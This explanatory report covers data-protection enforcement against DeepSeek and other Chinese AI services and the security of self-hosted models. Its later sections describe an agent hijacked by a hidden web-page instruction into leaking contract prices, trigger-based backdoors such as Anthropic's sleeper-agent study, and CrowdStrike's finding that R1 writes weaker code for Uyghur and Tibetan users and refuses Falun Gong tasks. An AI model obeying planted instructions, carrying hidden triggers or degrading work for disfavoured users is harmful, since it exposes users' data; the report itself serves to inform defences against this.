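India's finance ministry told its staff in January 2025 not to use AI tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office devices, saying they endangered the confidentiality of government documents. NÚKIB counted India among the countries that had acted against DeepSeek. If it was referring to this advice, its list included a measure that applied equally to ChatGPT, the leading American chatbot.

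Taiwan has more reason than most to fear Chinese intelligence, but its armed forces similarly apply the same rule to Chinese and American models. Personnel may not put military information, personal data or classified content into DeepSeek, ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. Taiwan News reports that the ban also covers two Taiwanese systems, one of them developed by a government weapons institute for military use. The directive's reasoning is that AI platforms in general collect and analyse large amounts of what users enter.

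A rule of this kind protects secrets from careless employees and hackers at any provider, as well as from a Chinese government order. Officials also do not have to find out which model is inside a product or which company runs it. However, staff lose useful tools, including some that could run safely on the government's own computers. Staff who find the rule too strict may also ignore it and use a chatbot on their own phones, where their employer can't see what they enter.

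## What have data-protection regulators found and ordered?

The security agencies mostly left ordinary people to decide whether to use DeepSeek, but data-protection regulators can act on their behalf. In the European Union, they can demand information from a company, order it to stop using people's data, and fine it up to 20 million euros or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The published cases on Chinese AI services are mainly about DeepSeek. Italy blocked it and South Korea got it to change its practices, but Berlin's regulator failed to persuade Apple and Google to remove its app.

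### Italy's block

In late January 2025, the consumer group Euroconsumers and its Italian member complained about DeepSeek's privacy policy, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. On 28 January, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, gave DeepSeek 20 days to say which personal data it collected, why, on what legal basis, and whether it stored them in China. The Garante also asked whether DeepSeek trained its models on personal data scraped from the web, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a study of regulators' responses to the company.

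DeepSeek replied to the Garante the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante confirmed that the app was gone from the stores but found that the website still worked and registered users could still log in. DeepSeek's argument had some basis, because a website does not count as offering Europeans a service under Article 3(2) of the GDPR merely because they can open it. But Italians had been able to download the app from their own app stores until that week. According to Christakis, every European regulator that considered DeepSeek's argument rejected it.

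On 30 January the Garante ordered DeepSeek's Hangzhou and Beijing companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy, effective on receipt. Most of the faults listed in *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (Garante, 2025) were failures to inform users or cooperate with the regulator. DeepSeek had published its privacy policy only in English, had not given a legal basis for each use of the data, and had not answered the Garante's main questions. The Garante also found that storing the data in China violated the GDPR's safeguards, particularly the duty to keep data secure. The order did not analyse Chinese law, describe any access by Chinese officials, or mention the exposed database that Wiz had reported the day before.

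The Garante called its restriction "definitive", but it issued the order urgently while opening a full investigation. Christakis reported in early 2026 that the block was still in force, and the Garante does not appear to have lifted it or announced the investigation's result since then. By contrast, the Garante blocked ChatGPT in March 2023 and let it return within weeks, after OpenAI added privacy notices and a way to opt out of training. The Garante later fined OpenAI 15 million euros, but a court in Rome has annulled the fine.

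### South Korea's findings on prompts sent to ByteDance's cloud company

DeepSeek launched in South Korea on 15 January 2025, with a privacy policy in Chinese and English but not Korean. On 31 January the country's Personal Information Protection Commission emailed it questions, because DeepSeek had no representative there. The commission soon discovered that DeepSeek was passing user data to other companies. At its request, DeepSeek removed the app from Korean app stores on 15 February. The removal was milder than the Italian block, since people who already had the app could keep using it.

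In preliminary findings published on 24 April, the commission said DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States without telling the users or getting their consent. One recipient, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a ByteDance affiliate that sells cloud services, had received the text of users' prompts. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025), DeepSeek replied that Volcano Engine was legally separate from ByteDance, and that DeepSeek had sent the data to improve security and the app's design. The commission saw no need to send whole prompts for those purposes. DeepSeek had stopped sending them on 10 April.

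DeepSeek disclosed the contents of prompts to another Chinese company without telling its users. This is more serious than what NowSecure and South Korea's intelligence service had reported. NowSecure had seen only device and usage data going to ByteDance's cloud, and the intelligence service had warned that chats could go there. The finding is well supported, because DeepSeek gave the commission documents about its overseas transfers and defended the practice without denying it. The published findings do not include any disclosure to the Chinese government.

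The commission also found that DeepSeek had trained its models on users' prompts without letting users refuse. DeepSeek added an opt-out on 17 March. Its terms barred children under 14, but it had no age check at registration until it added one during the inspection. DeepSeek's early privacy policy mentioned "keystroke patterns", but the company told the commission that it had never collected them in any country and had written the clause while still designing the service. The published accounts do not describe any test of that claim.

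The commission recommended that DeepSeek establish a legal basis for sending data abroad, delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano Engine, and publish a Korean-language privacy policy. It separately advised the company to delete children's data, improve security and appoint a Korean representative. Under Korean law, such a recommendation becomes equivalent to a binding order if the company accepts it within ten days. The company must then report on its progress within 60 days.

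DeepSeek returned to the Korean app stores on 28 April, about ten weeks after leaving them. Christakis and Raj report that it accepted the recommendations, though The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes the acceptance as partial. Nam Seok, who led the commission's investigation, promised at least two follow-up reviews. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025, but its entry for that day refers to a finding presented in the final round of a competition for the year's best administrative work. It is unclear whether the commission has confirmed that Volcano Engine no longer holds the prompts.

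### Berlin turns to the app stores

Several German state privacy regulators opened a coordinated investigation of DeepSeek in February 2025. On 6 May Berlin's commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to remove its apps from German app stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the legal conditions for doing so, but DeepSeek did none of these.

Matussek reports in *Apple, Google told DeepSeek app is illegal in Germany* that Kamp could have fined DeepSeek but decided against it because she could not have collected the money in China. Apple and Google run their European app stores through companies in Ireland, which are subject to European authorities and courts. On 27 June she therefore reported DeepSeek to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Article 16 lets anyone report illegal material and requires the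 platform to review the report.

"The transfer of user data by DeepSeek to China is unlawful," Kamp said in a press release from the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025). She argued that DeepSeek had produced no convincing evidence that China protected Germans' data as well as the EU did. She said Chinese authorities had extensive access to companies' data, and that users had no enforceable rights or effective legal remedies in China.

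Neither Google nor Apple removed the app. Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back* reported that by August 2025 Google had announced it did not intend to remove it, and Apple had not replied to the commissioner. Christakis wrote in early 2026 that both had declined. Neither company seems to have publicly changed its position since. Even if they had removed the app, DeepSeek's website would still have worked, as it did in Italy after the app disappeared from the stores.

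Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises Christakis's objections to Kamp's method. A notice under Article 16 informs a platform of an allegation but does not oblige it to remove anything. Apple and Google would have had to settle a difficult privacy dispute themselves, and might have removed the app in one EU country and kept it in another. For companies that have no European base and refuse to cooperate, Christakis would allow a binding order to the platforms under Article 9 of the same law, as a last resort. The platforms could challenge such an order in court, which would be fairer but might have gone badly for Kamp, since a judge could have examined whether DeepSeek "transfers" data at all.

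### When does data going to China count as a transfer?

Kamp accused DeepSeek of violating Article 46, the part of the GDPR's transfer chapter that requires safeguards for sending data to countries like China. In the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, a transfer must meet three conditions:

- The sender is a controller or processor (an organisation that handles data on a controller's behalf) and is subject to the GDPR for the data in question.
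- The sender discloses the data to another controller or processor, or makes them available to it.
- The recipient is in a country outside the European Economic Area.

Christakis thinks Kamp relied on the wrong part of the law, because DeepSeek collects chats directly from private users instead of receiving them from another organisation.

By contrast, a company that puts its customers' data into DeepSeek is itself subject to the transfer rules. If a firm in Lyon pastes customer complaints into the chatbot, it is responsible for the data in them and is sending that data to a separate organisation in China. The French regulator can fine the firm without having to pursue DeepSeek in Hangzhou. In February 2025, Aleid Wolfsen, the chairman of the Dutch privacy regulator, warned users that other people's data could end up in China if they uploaded it.

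DeepSeek could also make a transfer itself by passing Europeans' data to another Chinese company, as it did with Korean prompts. Kamp's press release refers to "Chinese data processors", so part of her case might still be valid on this ground, but it does not name them or describe what they received.

The table shows what the regulators found on each of DeepSeek's duties under the GDPR.

| GDPR article | Duty | Finding on DeepSeek |
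|---|---|---|
| 6 | Have a legal basis for each use of data | Italy: not specified in enough detail |
| 12–14 | Inform users clearly | Italy: incomplete policy, in English only |
| 27 | Appoint a representative in the EU | Italy: none |
| 31 | Cooperate with regulators | Italy: main questions unanswered |
| 32 | Keep data secure | Italy: violated by storage in China |
| 46 | Provide safeguards for transfers | Berlin: no convincing evidence of equivalent protection |

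Only Article 46 depends on a transfer. Article 32 may be the best alternative for a regulator worried about the Chinese state, because it requires security that matches the risks, including unauthorised access. DeepSeek could reply that access under a valid Chinese order is authorised, an argument the Garante did not address.

If Christakis is right, a Chinese company that opens a European office and lets colleagues in China read its users' data must comply with the transfer chapter, but one that collects everything directly in China may not have to. This is odd, because the second company's users' data are at least as exposed to Chinese law.

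### Enforcing the GDPR against a company with no European office

Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its European headquarters normally takes the lead. DeepSeek has no office in the EU, so each national regulator can act for people in its own country. Thirteen European jurisdictions opened investigations, according to Christakis, but few have published results. Ireland's regulator sent DeepSeek questions on 29 January 2025, and a year later Christakis and Raj found no public information about what followed.

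Greece got a more concrete result when DeepSeek appointed an EU representative. The Greek regulator had opened an investigation in February 2025, after a request from the civil-society group Homo Digitalis, and issued an interim ruling on 21 May. A week later DeepSeek announced that it had appointed Prighter, a firm in Vienna, and the regulator closed that part of the case. Users and regulators can now send requests and complaints to a European address. But Prighter does not run DeepSeek's servers, and appointing a representative does not give DeepSeek a European headquarters or a single lead regulator.

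Other regulators warned the public. Luxembourg's regulator advised people never to enter personal or confidential data into DeepSeek's online service, and Poland's recommended "extreme caution". Such warnings can take effect quickly without the company's cooperation, but users have to protect themselves.

In February 2025 the European Data Protection Board, which cannot itself fine companies, broadened its ChatGPT task force to cover the enforcement of privacy law against AI companies in general. It also saw a need for a quick-response team for urgent cases. The board did not name DeepSeek in its announcement, and it does not appear to have published any findings about a Chinese AI service since.

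DeepSeek cooperated in South Korea and resisted in Europe, but it had no office in either place, so the lack of one cannot fully explain the difference. Christakis and Raj point to the Korean commission's reputation for tough enforcement. The commission has ordered companies to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. They also think DeepSeek had commercial reasons to cooperate.

The regulators' demands also differed. The Korean commission asked for changes that DeepSeek could make within weeks and did not require it to keep Koreans' data out of China. To satisfy Kamp, DeepSeek would have had to withdraw its German apps, stop sending Germans' data to China, or prove, without being able to change Chinese law, that the data was as well protected there as in the EU.

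DeepSeek may also be able to do without much of the European market. Its downloads rose by 960 percent in the nine months after R1's release, and its estimated market share is highest in China, followed by Belarus, Cuba and Russia. Christakis and Raj attribute its low share in the West to regulators. Regulation may have contributed, but many Western users already had ChatGPT and may have had little reason to switch.

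### Ireland's test of Chinese law

The TikTok case is the fullest European test of whether data are safe under Chinese law. TikTok has an Irish company, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission could lead the case and enforce its decision. The commission opened its inquiry in September 2021. TikTok stored Europeans' data in the United States and Singapore, but staff in China could open them remotely (The Irish Times, *TikTok given High Court permission to challenge €530m fine*, 2025). The commission treated that access as a transfer to China. A company therefore can't avoid the transfer rules by storing data in Singapore if a separate company's engineers in Beijing can read the data.

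TikTok relied on standard contractual clauses, which are model terms approved by the European Commission that commit the recipient to protecting the data. Under *Schrems II*, TikTok also had to check that Chinese law would let the recipient keep that commitment and protect the data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to the EU's.

In a decision dated 30 April 2025 and announced on 2 May, the Irish commission found that TikTok had not shown this. It fined TikTok 485 million euros for the transfers and 45 million for failing to tell users about them properly, according to Simmons & Simmons' *International data transfers* (2026). TikTok's October 2021 privacy policy had not named China as a destination. The commission also ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers unless it complied with the GDPR within six months.

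TikTok appealed, and the Irish courts let the transfers continue in the meantime. In November 2025, Mr Justice Rory Mulcahy of the High Court found strong evidence that a suspension would harm TikTok's business, but wrote that "the possibility of harm to fundamental rights is far from certain" (quoted in Irish Legal News' *High Court*). The Supreme Court kept the suspension on hold on 30 April 2026.

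The High Court upheld both findings of violation in June 2026. TikTok had argued that a company only had to satisfy itself that the data would be protected. According to Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026), the court rejected this because a company must carry out an adequate assessment and be able to demonstrate the result. The regulator can find a violation if the company's assessment has a gap, without independently studying the foreign country's law.

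The case therefore establishes only that TikTok failed to prove that Chinese law protects data well enough, and leaves open whether it does. That finding required no evidence that Chinese officials had read anyone's data. To meet the burden of proof, a company would have to explain how users are protected when the security agencies approve their own demands and can keep those demands secret.

The court also found that the commission had wrongly refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law that TikTok submitted, and had failed to explain why TikTok's Project Clover, a programme of privacy measures that includes replacing identifying details with codes, did not justify a different order. The court set aside the corrective orders and sent the question back to the commission, so TikTok could continue the transfers.

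Reports conflict on whether the court upheld the full 530 million euro fine. Stanciuc (2026), in *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*, reported that it had. But according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*, the June ruling upheld only the commission's right to fine TikTok and left the amount for a further judgment. The court delivered a separate judgment on the fines on 30 June (*TikTok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commissioner*; Mulcahy, 2026). The commission said at the time that it would decide "in the coming period" whether to pursue new sanctions, according to The News International's *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review* (2026). It does not appear to have announced a new decision on the transfers by December 2026.

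If the commission decides on reconsideration that measures like Project Clover make access from China safe enough, that could matter to AI companies. Replacing names with codes probably works better for a list of watched videos than for chatbot conversations, in which people often describe their jobs, families and illnesses in enough detail to identify themselves.

### Kimi, Qwen, MiniMax and Z.ai

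China's own investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot, which Stan described, was not meant to protect foreign users. It is unclear whether any regulator outside China has opened a case on Kimi, Qwen, MiniMax or Z.ai, because regulators do not always announce early inquiries and a complaint can take months to become public.

A European case against Kimi would probably resemble the one against DeepSeek, because Kimi's developer, Moonshot, also collects users' chats directly in China. Regulators would face the same question about transfers and the same difficulty in collecting a fine.

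Z.ai and MiniMax would be closer to TikTok's position, although their contracting companies are in Singapore instead of Ireland. The EU has not recognised Singapore's data protection as adequate either. If the GDPR applies to their services, a Singapore company that lets its Chinese parent's staff read Europeans' prompts would be transferring data to China and would have to justify the transfer. People in Beijing and Shanghai opened a link that a researcher had planted in a MiniMax prompt, which would give a regulator reason to ask who has such access. Because that prompt was a test, the regulator would still need evidence about real users' data.

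## Does running a Chinese model outside China remove the concern?

If the British engineering firm runs Kimi's weights on its own server, its supply contract never reaches Moonshot. This closes the main route by which the Chinese state could obtain the firm's prompts, as long as no other program sends the text out. A firm that pays a Western company to run the model gets the same protection only if that company runs the model itself. Neither arrangement changes how the model behaves, and a model that behaves badly can expose data to people with no connection to China.

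### Why weights can't send data by themselves

A separate program, called the serving software, loads the model's weights into memory and splits the prompt into tokens. It then uses a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. None of these steps opens a network connection, so the model would still work if the firm disconnected its server from the internet.

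Text can still leave through the programs around the weights. Some serving software reports usage statistics to its makers, and code that a developer ships with a model can open a network connection. A chat window can also leak text if the browser loads images automatically. If the model's answer includes an image link whose address contains a sentence from the contract, the browser sends that sentence to whoever runs the site.

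Agents create more ways for data to leak. Suppose the firm's Kimi agent can read the contract and open web pages. It visits a page where an attacker has hidden an instruction to copy the contract's prices into a web address and open that address. If the agent follows the instruction, the attacker gets the prices, even though the model is running in the firm's own building. The firm can prevent this by letting the server connect only to approved addresses.

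In principle, a developer could train a model to do this without an outside attacker, for instance by sending files to a certain address whenever it reads a certain phrase. There appears to be no public case of a Chinese open-weight model doing so. The developer would run a considerable risk of being caught, because thousands of strangers run the same file and some record their network traffic. A dishonest operator could get users' text much more easily by running a hosted service.

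### Could a downloaded model contain malware?

DHS wrote in its order against DeepSeek that "the models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", Bot Mutiny reported. Malware in the ordinary sense is a program, so it can do harm only if the computer runs it. A model usually comes with several other files, and the computer runs some of them.

| Part of the package | Possible harm | How to check |
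|---|---|---|
| Weights in an older Python format | Runs commands when the software opens the file | Choose a format that holds only numbers, or scan the file |
| Python code shipped with the model | Can do anything the user's account can do | Read it, or use the serving software's own version |
| Chat template, which arranges messages for the model | Adds hidden instructions, or exploits a flaw in the software that reads it | Read it and compare it with the developer's original |
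| Serving software and its add-ons | Sends data out or lets an intruder in | Install it from the official source and keep it updated |
| Copies that strangers have compressed or retrained | Any of the above, or altered behaviour | Download from the developer's own page |

Python programs use the older format, pickle, to save data, and a pickle file can include commands that Python runs while opening it. The large Chinese developers generally publish their weights in a newer format, safetensors, which holds only the numbers and a description of their layout. The Python code that accompanies a model is probably the greater danger, since a model with a new design may need its developer's code until serving software supports it. An engineer who wants to try a model on the day it is released may approve that code without reading it.

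A checksum, a short fingerprint of a file, can confirm that a download matches what DeepSeek published, but not that the published file was harmless. Scanners look for known dangerous commands and can miss disguised ones. A firm can also run the package on an isolated machine with made-up data and watch which files it opens and which network addresses it tries to reach. Harmful code could wait for weeks before acting, so the restrictions on outgoing connections should remain in place after the test.

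No public report appears to have identified malware in DeepSeek's official model files. DHS's warning is reasonable for packages that include unreviewed code, but the same danger applies to such packages from any developer. An agency could deal with it by allowing only safe file formats and code it has read.

### Who can read the prompt

| Route | Who can read the prompt | Whose law applies | What the user can verify |
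|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's app or API | The developer and companies it shares data with | China's, and Singapore's if the service runs there | The first server that receives the text |
| Router | The router and the provider it chooses, possibly the developer | That of each company and of each server's location | Which provider the router names |
| Western brand that forwards to a Chinese company | Both companies | That of both companies and of each server's location | The brand's list of subcontractors, if it is accurate |
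| American or European cloud provider | The cloud provider | That of the provider's home and of the data centre | The chosen region, the contract and any audit reports |
| The firm's own hardware | The firm, and anyone who breaks in | The firm's own country | All outgoing traffic and every file on the machine |

A Western brand can mislead users about where their data goes. Atlas Cloud, for example, forwarded its customers' requests to MiniMax. Any Western app could do the same by having its server call DeepSeek's API, and a user who recorded their own laptop's traffic would see only a connection to the Western company. European law requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to get authorisation before it brings in subcontractors, so its list of subcontractors is a good place to check for a Chinese provider. Source code and drawings that contain no personal data may need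 a separate contract clause.

People also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a Chinese model sends text to its developer. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security essay by a former State Department official, notes that the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have integrated models from Z.ai, and concludes that "Chinese systems may process millions of fragments of proprietary American code each day". This may be true if "systems" means models. But if Cursor or an American host runs the weights, Z.ai receives none of that code.

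A model's licence can require a cloud provider to make an agreement with the developer. Under the licence for Kimi K3, a company that sells access to models and has total annual revenue above $20 million needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can use K3 commercially. Any large American cloud provider would exceed that limit. The agreement might cover only payment, but customers may never see its terms, so they should ask whether the provider gives Moonshot any usage data.

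A well-known host does not necessarily vouch for the models it offers. Microsoft announced in 2025 that it had tested DeepSeek's R1 before offering it. According to Just Security, Microsoft now states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly, including the open-weight Chinese ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and it leaves safety evaluation to the customer. Amazon and Google have never publicly claimed to have tested a particular Chinese model. Customers of these providers send their data to servers outside China, but they still have to judge the model's behaviour themselves.

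### Hidden behaviour in the weights

A developer can train a model to behave normally until a particular word or date appears in the prompt. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Nobody can reliably find such a trigger by inspecting the billions of numbers that make up a model, and testers will find it only if they happen to try the right input. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee had this sort of problem in mind when they warned in November 2026 that Chinese models can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may miss.

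No public evidence appears to show that a Chinese developer has planted a trigger. The closest thing to one appears in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), in which the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike studied how R1 writes code. CrowdStrike ran the full model from its downloaded weights, so filters in DeepSeek's app or API could not affect the results.

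The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the task. One version described R1 as an assistant that writes code for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. Others mentioned hospitals, American retailers, Uyghurs, or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. None of these details was relevant to the tasks. With 121 versions and five attempts at each task, every model in the study received 30,250 prompts. A second language model graded the code for security. On 85 answers that a person had also graded, it was 91 percent accurate in judging whether the code was vulnerable.

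Without any added details, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time. When the system prompt placed the work at an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2 percent. CrowdStrike describes the increase as almost 50 percent, which many readers could mistake for the share of flawed code. The increase was about eight percentage points, or 43 percent of the original rate. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so the number with vulnerable code rose from about 48 to 68.

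Even if all the answers were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance about three times in a hundred, so a few such gaps among 121 versions would be unsurprising. But CrowdStrike found significant increases for Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, all subjects that the Communist Party considers sensitive, and chance gaps would not be expected to fall on those subjects in particular. The grading errors probably don't explain the pattern either, unless the second model graded code with political content more harshly. The effect is likely real, though its exact size is uncertain.

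In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community group. R1 produced a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but the site didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open that page and read the members' data. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. In 35 percent of the versions, passwords were stored with weak protection or none. Sites R1 built for a football fan club had much less serious flaws. A group that published such a site for its Uyghur members would expose their data to anyone on the internet, including Chinese intelligence, even if it had never sent DeepSeek a prompt.

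R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 percent of the time, while the Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, it worked out a detailed plan for the program and then gave a one-line refusal. There was no outside filter, so the refusals must come from the weights.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code, and it did not conclude, as VentureBeat wrote, that DeepSeek "is weaponizing Chinese regulatory compliance". It suggests that training to follow the party's values may have taught the model to associate certain names with bad things, and that these associations might then have affected its programming. Researchers call this kind of side effect, in which training for one narrow purpose worsens a model's behaviour elsewhere, emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike did not test this explanation.

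No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on DeepSeek's V4 models, Kimi K3 or the current Qwen models. CrowdStrike found similar and often stronger biases in the smaller version of R1 that DeepSeek built on Meta's Llama. An American base model can therefore acquire the behaviour, so it is harder for buyers to avoid by checking only a model's origin. Enterprise DNA's *Congress Probes Chinese AI Security Risks for Business* (2026) reports that Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting firm, has also documented code vulnerability risks in Chinese models, but it is unclear whether the firm's tests resembled CrowdStrike's.

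CAISI found that DeepSeek's models have weak resistance to hijacking. This endangers data more directly than biased code does, because an agent that obeys a malicious email can give away files at once, while flawed code endangers data only if someone uses it without catching the flaw. Political bias in ordinary answers does not itself put data at risk, though it makes a model less reliable. For example, Just Security reports that Estonia's foreign intelligence service found R1 distorting facts about the Baltic states, which is a good reason for a school not to rely on it for a history lesson.

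### Should bans cover self-hosted models?

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 started a debate in Silicon Valley over whether to ban Chinese open-weight models (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). By mid-October, instead of imposing a blanket ban, the US government was relying on limits on official purchases, technical defences and support for American competitors (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). The DHS order, which covers even self-hosted DeepSeek models, applies to civilian agencies but may also influence private companies. Experts expect software firms and cloud providers to take notice (The Star, 2026, *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models*).

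The House chairmen's comparison with Huawei is mainly about how hard it is to remove a technology once it has spread. In 2012 Congress was warned about network equipment made by Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think models will be harder to trace than radio masts, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. They expect removing entrenched models would take years and cost taxpayers billions, as Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

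The comparison works better for dependence than for data. A network carries its customers' traffic through the supplier's equipment, which the supplier usually continues to maintain and update. A downloaded model runs without contact with its developer, who cannot switch it off or change it. Replacing a model may also be easier than the chairmen suggest, since DoorDash told them it could move most of its uses to other models almost at once.

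Depending on a Chinese model could still become a problem when a company needs the next version. The committees report that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness against control. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, a company that had built its products around Kimi could keep the old version or switch to another developer. It could also move to Moonshot's hosted API, but then it would start sending its prompts to Moonshot.

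Just Security argues that an ordinary use of a Chinese model can later become a critical one, for example if a defence contractor buys code that a start-up wrote with the model. But it opposes a rushed ban, because nobody can recall downloaded weights and a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments. It recommends that the government test the models, set standards for all developers and then base restrictions on the results. It estimates that regular evaluations by CAISI would cost $60 million a year.

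It cites the 2024 ban on Kaspersky's products as a precedent for such restrictions. Kaspersky's antivirus software had privileged access to customers' computers and received regular updates from a company subject to Russian law. A Chinese developer's API is fairly similar because, unlike weights on a disconnected server, it gives the developer continuing access to customers' text. The proposed standards are also limited, because a test can reveal a hidden trigger but can't prove that there is none.

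Some arguments for a ban have little to do with users' data. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, objects that American chips and cloud services are helping Chinese models spread, which is a dispute about industrial competition. The House committees also point to attacks on South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A law against American companies running DeepSeek would not have stopped that attacker.

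Self-hosted models have no data path to China, which is a strong argument against a general ban on them, at least if the purpose is to protect prompts from the Chinese state. The risk of hidden behaviour is a better reason to keep the models out of weapons systems and power stations, where one failure could be disastrous and nobody can rule out a trigger for such behaviour. South Australia takes a middle course by exempting open models that agencies can inspect.

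### What an organisation can do

If staff use the developer's own app or API, the only dependable protection is to keep confidential text out of it. Staff should also opt out of having their data used to train models. An organisation that blocks the app should offer an approved alternative. Programmers can keep passwords and access keys outside the folders that a coding assistant reads, and use keys that expire quickly.

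Customers of a router can restrict requests to named providers and turn off automatic switching to others. They should then ask each provider in writing whether it runs the model itself. They can also plant their own canary links, as Dragos did.

With a cloud provider, much depends on the contract, which should specify where the model runs, name every company that handles the text, and forbid forwarding the text without notice. Customers can turn off optional logging of prompts, and for the most sensitive work they can look for a service that uses confidential computing. Before choosing a model, they should find out whether the provider has tested it or leaves testing to customers.

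A firm that runs the model on its own hardware has the most control and the most work. Some serving software accepts requests without a password unless an administrator sets one, so a careless installation could expose prompts much as DeepSeek's open database did. The server should be able to reach only the network addresses it needs. An agent should have access only to the files its task requires, and a person should approve any email or command that could send data out or delete it.

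These limits on agents are just as useful when a cloud provider runs the model, and so is CrowdStrike's advice to test a model thoroughly in the setting where it will be used rather than rely only on general benchmarks. For example, a company that writes software for a Tibetan charity should include the charity's name and purpose in its tests, check the code with a security scanner and a human reviewer, and repeat the tests whenever it changes the model. Keeping a copy of the current weights and a second model that has passed the same tests would let the company continue working if the developer stops publishing new versions.

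## How much of the risk is particular to Chinese services?

American and Chinese chatbot companies both collect what users type and handle it in similar ways, and both countries' laws let the government demand it. The larger differences are in how easily each state can get the text and what it could do to a particular user with it. If the two countries' services were equally risky, Beijing would have a point when it complains that Washington is politicising trade.

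### What American companies collect

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), the Stanford researchers King, Klyman and colleagues compared 28 policies and help pages from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train their models on people's chats by default, and Meta and Amazon gave no clear way to opt out. Every company seemed to keep at least some chat data indefinitely, mostly to investigate abuse or check quality. Business customers' text was usually exempt from training.

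The study describes policies as of May 2025, apart from one later change at Anthropic. Anthropic had trained on consumers' chats only if they switched the setting on. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded the change to training unless users switch it off. The companies have revised their policies several times since, but the default remains the same at the three best-known services:

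| Service | Trains on chats | How long it keeps them | Exceptions after an opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, or longer for legal or security reasons | May train on a whole conversation if the user rates an answer |
| Gemini (Google) | Unless the user turns off "Keep Activity" | 18 months by default, or 72 hours with the setting off | Uses chats that accompany feedback |
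| Claude (Anthropic) | Unless the user opts out | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | Uses chats flagged for safety review or reported by the user |

The details come from OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) and its help page *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), and Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* and *Updates to our consumer terms*. They also come from the July 2026 wording of Anthropic's policy, which the tracking site ConductAtlas compared with the previous version. OpenAI revised its policy again in September 2026. The opt-out remained, according to an automated summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI privacy policy*.

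People also read some of the chats. Google disconnects conversations from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers, and keeps reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes the originals. King and colleagues report that contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters they routinely saw identifying information, and that the reporters identified at least one user.

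DeepSeek also trains on users' chats by default and lets them opt out. Opting out is harder with Kimi than with Gemini, though Gemini users who opt out can't keep new chats in their history and lose access to some connected apps. OpenAI promises more firmly than DeepSeek to erase deleted chats, but a court can override that promise. In May 2025, an American judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. The requirement to preserve newly deleted chats lasted more than four months.

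The companies' terms on government requests are also similar. OpenAI may give data to authorities if it believes in good faith that the law requires this, or if it decides in its "sole discretion" that a user has broken its terms. Anthropic adopted a good-faith standard in July 2026, and DeepSeek also has one. The risk from such clauses depends on which government makes the request.

### What the American government can demand

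American police normally need a warrant to get the text of someone's chats from a company. To issue one, a judge must find probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that the chats contain evidence of a crime. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a company subject to American jurisdiction must hand over data it controls even if the data are stored abroad. Congress passed the act after Microsoft refused to surrender emails stored in Dublin and won in an appeals court, and the act made the case moot. Storing a German user's chats in Ireland therefore does little to keep them from an American court, much as storing them in Singapore does little to keep them from the Chinese government if engineers in China can open the database.

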